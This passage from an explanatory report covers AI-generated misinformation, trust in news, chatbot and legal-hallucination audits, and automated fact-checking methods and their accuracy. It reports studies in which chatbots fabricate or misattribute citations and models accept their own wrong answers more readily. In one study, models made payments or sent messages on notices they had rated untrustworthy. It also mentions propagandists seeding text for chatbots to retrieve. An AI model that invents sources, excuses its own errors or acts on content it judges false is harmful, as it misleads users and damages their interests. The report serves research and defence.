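| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.03 |

This is evidence of general distrust, but the effect was small. For *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the drop was equivalent to one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one point. The trusted outlets lost less than 1% of their initial ratings, and the others lost between 6% and 12%. The losses are much more alike when measured in standard deviations, as in the presentation. Whether trust fell evenly or shifted slightly towards established outlets therefore depends on which measure is used.

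Readers' later behaviour points more clearly towards a shift. The researchers could match about 6,000 participants to their browsing and subscription records. In the first three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited *Süddeutsche Zeitung* 2.5% more often each day than the comparison group. The difference then shrank, and after the fifth day it was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, retention was 1.1 percentage points higher among those who had taken the quiz, and cancellations were about a third lower.

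Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers choose outlets by how noisy their information is. AI adds noise to every outlet, but a trustworthy one can filter some of it out. Suppose a good newspaper has a noise level of 1 and a poor website has 4. If AI adds 2 to each and the newspaper filters out half of the added noise, their levels become 2 and 6. The newspaper is less reliable than before, so readers trust it less, but they have more reason to use it because its advantage over the website has grown from 3 to 4.

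The results are consistent with this model but don't prove it. The experiment recorded visits only to *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, so it is unclear whether participants read less elsewhere or read more news overall. Visits rose among heavy readers but did not change among light readers. The AI quiz did not raise the amount participants said they would pay for news. Since nearly all participants were subscribers who already trusted the newspaper, the experiment can't show whether people without a trusted source would find one or become more suspicious.

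The fall in trust may also be temporary. A survey of a different sample in February 2026, about a year after the quiz, found no remaining effect on trust or on concern about misinformation. The survey had far fewer participants, so it could have missed an effect on trust as small as the original one, but it would probably have detected a rise in concern as large as the original. Repeated encounters with fakes are also a much stronger influence than a single quiz, and might keep concern high.

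The same team has since run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). They planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. They would email one group an article and quiz on recognising AI-generated videos, email another an ordinary article, and send the third nothing. The registry lists the trial as completed in October 2025 but gives no results. The trial's main outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, so it may show whether the shift towards a trusted newspaper recurs, but it is not designed to measure whether trust in news falls.

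## What records of deployed systems and surveys show

The experiments used texts that researchers had chosen, so they can't show how much false machine-written text people encounter in everyday life, or whether trust has fallen since chatbots became common. Answering the first question requires knowing the total number of items that the false ones came from, because a thousand false articles would matter far more among ten thousand than among a billion.

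### Chatbots' answers about the news

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 EBU broadcasters put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, and graded 2,709 answers. The questions came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and were not meant to trick the chatbots.

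At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, though not necessarily a false statement. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which included links that did not support the claim and answers with no links. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. The accuracy figure is the closest to a rate of false text, although it also covers outdated facts and altered quotations.

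| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini considerably raised the overall share of answers with a significant problem, which would have been about 34% without it. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the earthquake's death toll, which kept changing, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

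Some features of the audit probably made the chatbots look worse. Each question asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Few users would ask for this, and it created more opportunities for sourcing errors. The journalists were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers' work, and they did not grade any human-written answers for comparison.

The BBC had run a smaller audit a few months earlier, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Better chatbots may not explain the whole drop, because the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance. That set therefore probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hardest for chatbots.

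These figures describe what chatbots write, so estimating people's exposure also requires knowing how often they ask. The EBU and BBC cite a survey of 48 countries in which 7% of people said they used AI assistants for news each week. If someone asked five questions a week like those in the audit, and each answer had a 20% chance of containing a significant inaccuracy, they would have a 67% chance of receiving at least one such answer that week. People who don't use assistants for news weekly might receive none directly.

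The EBU (2025) said it wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Tests of newer models in 2026 used different questions and scoring, so they don't update the 45% figure, and their results are mixed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

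The American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard turned Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda into questions with false premises, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The AI summaries above search results did worse. More Americans read those summaries (60%) than use chatbots (49%), according to Pew Research Center figures quoted by Digital Applied (2026).

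Full Fact (2026) got worse answers from chatbots when it asked about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Several chatbots repeated the misinformation, both before and after the charity had written about it. NPR's questions were also based on recent claims, so the age of a falsehood does not fully explain the difference. Chatbots can also mislead when their facts are right. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes accurate answers that left out context and so made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate, much like the paltering in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

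### Invented cases in court filings

Courts keep unusually good records of hallucinations because lawyers must cite earlier decisions, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a decision exists. In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He attached one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the full text of the invented case, with links to other invented cases.

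Both companies removed the text within days and replaced it with an image. Three years later, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that warned about hallucinated cases. Editors could correct these trusted sources quickly because everyone knew exactly which text was false.

The researcher Damien Charlotin has collected such rulings from around the world since 2025 in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which a judge suspected AI use but could not confirm it. An accusation by the opposing side is not enough. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from rulings. By November 2026 he had collected 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

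Most court cases over false AI-generated citations involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Legal training offers only partial protection, since about 40% of those responsible in the American cases counted by June were lawyers. A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

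Even the number of known cases is uncertain. In early June, Charlotin had listed 1,058 cases from the United States, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Their federal counts were fairly close (about 720, 673 and 645). Charlotin had about 340 cases from state courts, whose records are harder to search, and Westlaw had 152. All three counts include only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it.

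The share of lawsuits with a documented AI hallucination is a poor measure of how reliable AI-drafted filings are. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides an earlier count of 955 such American cases by roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include many cases in which nobody used a language model or cited any precedent. To illustrate with invented numbers, if only one case in 100 involved a legal argument drafted with AI, the rate among those would be one in 410. If courts also noticed only one hallucination in ten, it would be one in 41.

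Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered, and his count has recently been falling. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. By contrast, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), published in June, identified more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations and described the number as growing steadily. It also found that successive GPT models were not consistently less likely to invent legal citations.

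The two accounts may cover different periods. The counts for recent quarters are also likely to rise as Charlotin finds more rulings, and judges may write less about a problem that no longer surprises them. If the fall is real, better models may be one cause, but lawyers who have read about sanctions may also check their citations more often, and software can now flag a case that doesn't exist. Checking only that a case exists would miss a real case that a model has described wrongly.

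### Fake experts and viral fakes

Invented sources also appear in published articles. In June 2026 Techdirt published a complaint by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, about a website called News-USA Today. The site, which describes its journalism as "clear, accurate, and useful", had quoted five EFF experts within two months, none of whom existed.

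The EFF could easily verify this case because it knows who works there, but a reader wouldn't know. A quotation from a named expert at a real organisation normally makes an article more credible. The articles covered subjects as varied as police cameras and a son missing in Japan. One of the invented experts was called Sarah Chen, which fits Russell and colleagues' finding that language models overuse the name Sarah, though one name proves little. Richman attributes the quotations to AI but can't see how the site produces its articles. He also doesn't say how many articles the site published in those two months, so the five quotations can't be converted into a rate.

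Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, covers 112 items of false AI content that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The items include videos, audio and images as well as false statements by chatbots, so only part of the evidence concerns text.

The researchers judged 94 of the items (84%) substantively false or misleading, and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a harm model from an earlier project to assess whether each item might lead to consequences such as violence, financial loss or damage to health. They found a substantive potential for at least one such consequence in 46 items (41%), and little or none in the other 66.

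The 84% is a share of 112 items, which the study calls a snapshot and not an exhaustive sample. It can't be the share of AI-generated content that misleads people, because every item was collected as an example of misinformation. The harms are also mostly possibilities. The study states that more people in Britain than ever are exposed to false content from AI, which is plausible, but 112 selected items can't establish a trend. It also argues that misleading items give the public more reason to distrust information, but it did not measure whether the public became more distrustful.

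Full Fact reports that AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of the false claims and other material it checks. That share depends on what its staff choose to investigate, and they may look harder for AI fakes now that the subject attracts attention.

A larger and less selective collection comes from X, where users can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 posts that users had flagged in this way and found that the AI-generated ones were more often about entertaining subjects than the rest. Researchers can use this collection to work out what share of flagged misinformation comes from AI, but not *q*, the share of falsehoods among everything people read, because it leaves out accurate posts.

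### Reviews, posts and forum discussions

Warnings about general distrust are common in this field. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports one from the EBU's media director, who said that people who don't know what to trust end up trusting nothing. The EBU–BBC study did not test that claim. Websites offer some evidence on it, because they record what people do when no researcher is asking them questions.

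Among the critical Amazon reviews that Dibia collected in early 2026, those that accused a book of being machine-written complained much more than the others about shallow content (a difference of 0.9 standard deviations) and poor presentation (0.8). As in Kadoma and colleagues' study of freelance writers, poor quality may have made people suspect AI, rather than the reverse.

Dibia gathered the reviews over about a week, so they can't show whether accusations are becoming more common. Some of the books, particularly in the computing categories, came out before ChatGPT, so any suspicion that AI wrote them was probably mistaken. Reviewers complained about apparent AI text, but Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, in which books with large amounts of detected AI text sold well and took top positions in the rankings. None disclosed the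 use of AI.

LinkedIn users also seem to engage more with AI writing. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) analysed 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026. EditLens, a software tool, scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The researchers compared posts by the same person to avoid comparing popular authors with obscure ones. Each rise of 0.1 in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a fully machine-written post would receive about 16% more than a fully human one by the same author.

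Ten features of the posts together accounted for 92% of the association between AI score and engagement. Posts with higher scores were longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow, all of which were associated with more engagement. With the ten features held constant, the AI score had no clear connection with overall engagement, though a small one with comments remained.

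Engagement is also a poor measure of trust. Readers may comment on a post to call it nonsense, or like it without asking whether it is true. Still, the results suggest that readers were not avoiding AI-assisted posts, which fits the finding by Joos and colleagues that revising LinkedIn posts with AI did not change trust in them.

The missing links may matter more for truth than the extra likes. Among authors with at least two posts, the fifth who relied most on AI included a link in 12% of their posts, compared with 33% for the fifth who relied on it least. A link can lead to anything, but a post without one usually gives readers less to check. On LinkedIn, posts with links received 17% less engagement than the same author's other posts, so authors have an incentive to leave links out whether or not AI writes the text.

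The largest study of trust in online discussion, *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), measured trust in generative AI rather than trust in online communication. It analysed 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. Five people labelled each of 2,690 sample posts as expressing trust in AI, distrust, both or neither. The researchers used the 2,227 posts on which at least three of the five agreed to train and test software that classified the rest. Trust was slightly more common than distrust, and both shifted when companies released major models.

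The posts came from 39 Reddit communities about AI and related technology, including ones devoted to ChatGPT and OpenAI, whose members are not typical of the public. The distrust category is also quite broad. It includes, for example, a user's complaint that GPT-4 had stopped following instructions. Someone can make that complaint and still trust the emails they receive, so the balance between the two categories can't show whether AI has damaged trust between people.

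### What people say in surveys

Surveys can reach people who never post about AI. In late June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited.

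Most of that rise came before the latest year. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the figure was already 50% in June 2025. The two-point increase since then may not be real, because a sample of 3,488 has a margin of error of at least 1.7 percentage points and the earlier survey also had a margin of error.

The question is about AI in daily life, which includes jobs, privacy and schools. It doesn't mention false text or trust in what other people write. Someone could be more concerned than excited because an employer is replacing staff with software, yet have no doubts about the reviews they read.

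Pew published a longer survey on 17 June. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 5,119 of the 5,854 people invited from its panel took part between 17 and 23 February. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that views of AI and the speed of its advance were mostly negative, even among younger adults. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 40% expected AI to harm society, 67% distrusted the government to regulate it and 59% distrusted companies. These questions measure trust in institutions to manage AI, so someone worried about an AI-assisted cyberattack could answer them the same way as someone worried about fake news.

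In its yearly *Digital News Report*, an online survey covering 48 countries in 2025, the Reuters Institute at Oxford asks people whether they agree that they can trust most news most of the time. The share who agreed was 44% in 2021, 42% in 2022 and 40% in each year from 2023 to 2025. The survey runs early each year, so nearly all of the fall came before ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had many users. The 2021 figure was also unusually high because trust in news had risen during the pandemic.

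A stable average doesn't rule out an effect of AI on trust. Something else might have raised trust by as much as AI lowered it, or trust might have fallen for unfamiliar websites and risen for established ones, as Simon and Altay expect. The question covers only news, not messages from strangers.

Chatbots can attribute their own errors to established news outlets. In the EBU and BBC audit, 15% of chatbot answers that cited a participating broadcaster misrepresented its reporting with a significant inaccuracy. In a separate British survey for the BBC, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. People often mispredict their own reactions, but if these respondents are right, readers who turn to a source they know could lose trust in it because of chatbots' mistakes.

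### Whether AI caused a fall in trust

Even a clear fall in trust after 2022 would not prove that language models caused it. Trust in the press has been declining for decades in some countries. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who began measuring in 2022 could mistake a continuation of that decline for an effect of AI.

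Other influences on trust changed over the same years. Political parties attacked news organisations, social media companies changed how they moderated posts, and elections and wars prompted people to write many falsehoods. Warnings about AI also became more common, and these warnings can themselves lower trust.

Worry about AI text is therefore a poor measure of exposure to it. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation without showing them any false articles. People can also be exposed without worrying, as when someone believes a date that a language model made up. A survey of people's worries can reflect the falsehoods they have noticed or heard about, but it misses the ones they believed.

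A comparison between groups would be more convincing than a trend. Suppose, for illustration, that AI summaries appeared above search results in one region a year before they appeared in a similar region, and that during that year trust in online information fell by 5 points in the first region and 4 in the second. The summaries could account for only 1 of the 5 points, because the second region lost 4 points without them. Researchers would also need to ask about trust in particular kinds of message, such as reviews by strangers, and to record how much false text people had seen. Neither the platform studies nor the surveys do this.

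### Rising use despite distrust

People are using chatbots much more, even though they say they distrust them. The share of American adults who use them rose from 23% in 2023 to 33% in 2024 and 49% in 2026. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* reports Pew's results alongside the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT was the fastest app ever to reach one billion monthly users.

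The two trends may involve different people. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 52% are more concerned than excited, the overlap could be as small as 1% of adults. It is probably much larger, but the two percentages alone don't prove that anyone's behaviour contradicts their opinion. Many people also see AI summaries in search results without having chosen to use AI.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey which found that most users accept unreliable answers, and that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Accepting such answers may be reasonable for a recipe or a first draft, where mistakes do little harm. Mistakes can do serious harm if people rely on a chatbot in the same way for a court filing or medical advice.

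Some people rely on the sources a chatbot names, even if they don't open them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports another survey, which found that people trust AI answers only as much as the news brands they cite. A cited brand is useful evidence if the chatbot has reported it correctly, but sourcing was the most common failure in the EBU and BBC audit. The journalists in that audit sometimes needed hours to check a single answer. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time is unlikely to spend that long checking, regardless of how much they say they trust AI.

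## How automated fact-checking works and how accurate it is

Automated fact-checking systems check text before it reaches readers, most of whom have no time to check it themselves. Most of them follow roughly the same steps.

### From draft to verdict

Suppose a model writes, "The museum, which opened in 1931 in a former brewery, is the finest building in the city." The checker first splits this into single claims: the museum opened in 1931, its building used to be a brewery, and that building is the finest in the city. It does this because a sentence often contains both accurate and inaccurate claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that if a checker judges a three-claim sentence as a whole, strong evidence for two of the claims can hide a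 contradiction of the third.

Splitting can also cause errors. "It opened in 1931" can't be checked without the sentence before it. Many systems therefore rewrite each claim to stand alone, which may change its meaning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed, because the gains in accuracy come with added noise.

The second step is to choose the claims that can be checked. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) includes events and states that reliable outside sources could confirm, and excludes opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experiences, so the claim about the finest building is dropped. This filter exists mainly because the later steps use a lot of resources, according to *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026). It also has to recognise reported speech. "Posts online say that the vaccine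 changes DNA" can accurately report a false claim, and a checker that ignores the first four words will mark it as an error.

The checker then looks for evidence. It may first search for an existing fact-check of the claim, as in the pipeline that *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes. Otherwise it retrieves the most relevant passages from the web or a chosen database. The system in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), for example, finds five Wikipedia pages for each claim, splits them into passages and keeps the best five passages.

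A language model compares each claim with the passages retrieved for it and decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it unsettled. If the museum's own website gives 1934 and no page mentions a brewery, the website contradicts the date and the brewery claim remains unsettled. The system can then correct the date, cite the website, and either flag the brewery claim as unconfirmed or withhold it.

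### Scoring a whole answer

Min and colleagues also introduced the usual measure of an answer's accuracy:

score = supported claims / all claims

If the evidence supports 9 of an answer's 12 claims, the answer scores 0.75. A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, excluding refusals. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%, though these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

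The measure gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a false accusation of murder. It also favors short answers, since a model that writes one safe, true sentence scores 1. To account for length, Rajendhran and colleagues divide the number of checkable claims in an answer by the number in a typical answer, and cap the result at 1. They then take the harmonic mean of this result and the original score, so the final score is low if either is low. If a typical answer has 24 claims, the answer with 9 supported claims out of 12 scores 0.6, and the single true sentence scores 0.08.

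An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that a language model had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. These results don't support *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model was not making more false claims about obscure subjects. Unverifiable claims can be false, and models are most likely to invent details when the facts rarely appear in their training text. For the most obscure subjects, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 2% to 44%.

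Long answers are hard to get entirely right, even when each claim is quite reliable. If each of 12 claims has an independent 3% chance of containing an undetected error, the whole answer has a 0.97¹², or 69%, chance of containing none. Rajendhran and colleagues report an average of about 23 checkable claims per answer, which lowers the chance to 50%. For 95% of 12-claim answers to have no undetected errors, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.4%.

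Errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found more of them towards the end of biographies, and suggest this is partly because one mistake leads to others. When errors cluster, more answers have no errors than the calculation implies, but the remaining answers have more errors each.

### Before, after or instead of writing

Developers can supply evidence before a model writes, check the text afterwards, or train the model to leave out what it doesn't know. The first approach is already common, because chatbots increasingly search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users and tested four models on the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 14% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%.

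The researchers then reran the prompts that had led to a search, with search turned off. Three of the models were more factually accurate with search. GPT-5.3, for example, scored 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without it. Claude scored slightly lower with search (3.29 versus 3.41), perhaps because it often searched on questions it could have answered correctly without searching. Language models assigned these scores and came within one point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time, so small differences mean little.

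A model given evidence in advance may still not use it. At least 15% to 20% of the claims in answers that used search had no support in any page the search had returned, and these claims were less accurate than the others. Models also add unsupported claims when they are given the whole source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes October 2026 figures from Vectara, which tests how faithfully models summarise a document. For the latest models from four leading developers, the hallucination rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, although it very rarely guesses in Artificial Analysis' closed-book quiz, which suggests that admitting ignorance and keeping to a source are separate skills.

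Checking the finished text can catch these additions, but it makes the reader wait. Developers can instead do the checking during training. *Stick to What You Know* runs the checking steps on a model's own drafts and uses the verdicts to build data for training the model to keep to what it knows. Simply telling a model to be accurate is easier, but it barely improved the accuracy of the debunking chatbots in Costello and colleagues' experiments. A developer can combine all of these methods.

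### How often checkers are right

The standard test of the deciding step is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with a source document and a human judgment of whether the document supports it. The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

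In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, shared first place with a model called nimble-v4-max, with scores of about 79.5%. GauntletScore asks up to three language models from different companies questions about each claim, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On average over the 11 datasets, it accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones.

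Suppose this system checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. It will catch 77 of those but also reject 162 of the 900 supported claims, so only about a third of its rejections will be correct. Of the claims it accepts, 97% will be supported, up from 90% before the check. The system is therefore useful for flagging claims for an editor to check, but deleting every claim it rejects would remove about two supported claims for each unsupported one.

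Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They have published its verdict on every claim, so others can confirm the score, but they keep the system secret. The human judgments in the test are public, so any of the competing models may have been trained on them. The test also supplies the right document, whereas a checker in normal use has to find it, which can introduce more errors.

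Accuracy varies with the kind of text. On summaries of news articles, GauntletScore caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims, which was the best result on the leaderboard. These summaries are typically correct apart from one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. Arithmetic is easier to check, and *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin that uses a logic program to check financial claims against company filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

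### Weak sources and citations that don't fit

A claim is *grounded* if the sources an answer cites support it. A grounded claim can still be false, because the source may be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both groundedness and the credibility of the sources. The researchers asked four chatbots, in several ways, about each of 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine.

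| Chatbot, second half of 2025 | Credible sources | Grounded claims | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 85% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 86% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 74% | 4% |

Only about 2% of the sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited had low credibility, but the models cited 14 to 20 sources per conversation, so low-credibility sources appeared in many conversations. On the war in Ukraine, the researchers found about 130 citations of disinformation sites, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Some propagandists now publish large amounts of text hoping that chatbots will retrieve it.

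The way a user asked made little difference. When the user seemed to believe the false claim, the share of GPT-4o's sources that had low credibility rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, and the share changed even less for the other chatbots.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the links in research reports by 14 models supported the claims they were cited for. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the share that supported the cited claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. In Amani and colleagues' data, only 1% to 2% of citations were invented. Readers who check only whether the linked page exists will therefore miss most faulty citations.

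Onweller and colleagues found that more searching made language models' citations less reliable. When they raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think models mix up their sources when they have too many.

The method probably makes support look rarer than it is. When several sentences came before a citation, the software assumed that the citation was meant to cover them all. The language model that judged support counted uncertain cases as failures. The success rates in the main comparison are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered 30 questions instead of the 130 the paper describes.

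Other tests give very different figures, so no single number describes how often chatbots' citations are right. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and a 2026 benchmark in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. All three tests found a substantial number of citations that fail.

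### News too recent to check

A false claim about this morning's events may have no reliable evidence against it yet. A checker that looks for an earlier fact-check will find none, and a web search may return only the false story and copies of it. The checker should then label the claim "unverifiable", but that doesn't help a reader decide what to believe.

Vykopal and colleagues' results probably overstate how well chatbots handle such claims. Fact-checkers had already debunked all 100 test claims, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations. The chatbots were often repeating fact-checkers' findings. The researchers acknowledge that they mostly chose long-lived falsehoods, which limits what the study can show about new ones.

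### Checkers that share the writer's errors

A second model is a useful check only if it notices mistakes that the first one missed. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two models check the same claims, each accepts 10% of the false ones, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 1% of the false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 3.7%, nearly four times as many. Comparing the models' answers doesn't reveal these shared errors, because the answers agree.

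Different models often make the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, they would match by chance about 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

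*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that using a checker from another company barely helps. Pairing models from different families made their errors less similar but did not consistently reduce the number of false claims that both accepted. The accuracy of each model matters more, so the most accurate checker available is generally a better choice than the most different one. The researchers had open models judge the same fixed claims and did not test one model checking another's writing, where the overlap in errors could be larger.

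Asking a model to check its own work is even riskier. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 37% to 68% of its own.

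### Verdicts that models ignore

A correct verdict protects people only if something acts on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, studied this with 196 false notices, such as demands for payments or passwords, each paired with a genuine notice. Five models first rated how credible each notice was. A simulated user then asked the models to act on the notice, using tools that could send messages or make payments.

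The models often took the harmful action a notice called for even after rating the notice untrustworthy. Depending on the model, they did so for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower out of 7. Rating the notice first reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average.

A warning that some notices might be false reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also interfered with genuine tasks. After the warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 7% of false notices, down from 29%, but on only 48% of genuine ones, down from 89%. The actions it still took were more likely to be legitimate.

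Four of the five models were fairly small open ones, and the user had explicitly asked for the action, so larger models might carry it out less often. The results are still a good reason to enforce the checker's verdicts with separate software, which can block a payment or delete a sentence that the checker rejects, whether or not the writing model follows the verdict.

Kanaan and colleagues also asked models to rate AI-written stories and genuine public information on a seven-point scale. The genuine items scored only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. Two people audited 150 of the stories and found none that was verifiably false, so the models had little falsehood to detect, and the small gap is weak evidence of poor judgment. On real claims that fact-checkers had rejected, the gap was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

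### True claims in a misleading order

A checker that examines claims one at a time can approve a text that misleads as a whole. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, and she leaves him and later goes out with John. If a writer mentions the outing with John first, the text suggests that she provoked the violence, although each claim in it is true.

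The researchers produced thousands of these misleading texts by reordering events in summaries of books and television episodes. They measured how often a checker scored the accurate version higher than a misleading one. The FActScore method did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 64%, by judging each text as a whole. Splitting a text into claims makes small errors easier to find but discards the connections between the claims.

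Newer models may do better, and changing the order of events is easier to catch than most paltering because it makes the text wrong about what happened first, which a checker can test. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that tests the order of events, and it beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. A text that misleads by leaving something out may contain no false statements. *SoK* treats this as a limit on formal methods because the reader infers something false that the text doesn't state.

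### Cost and delay

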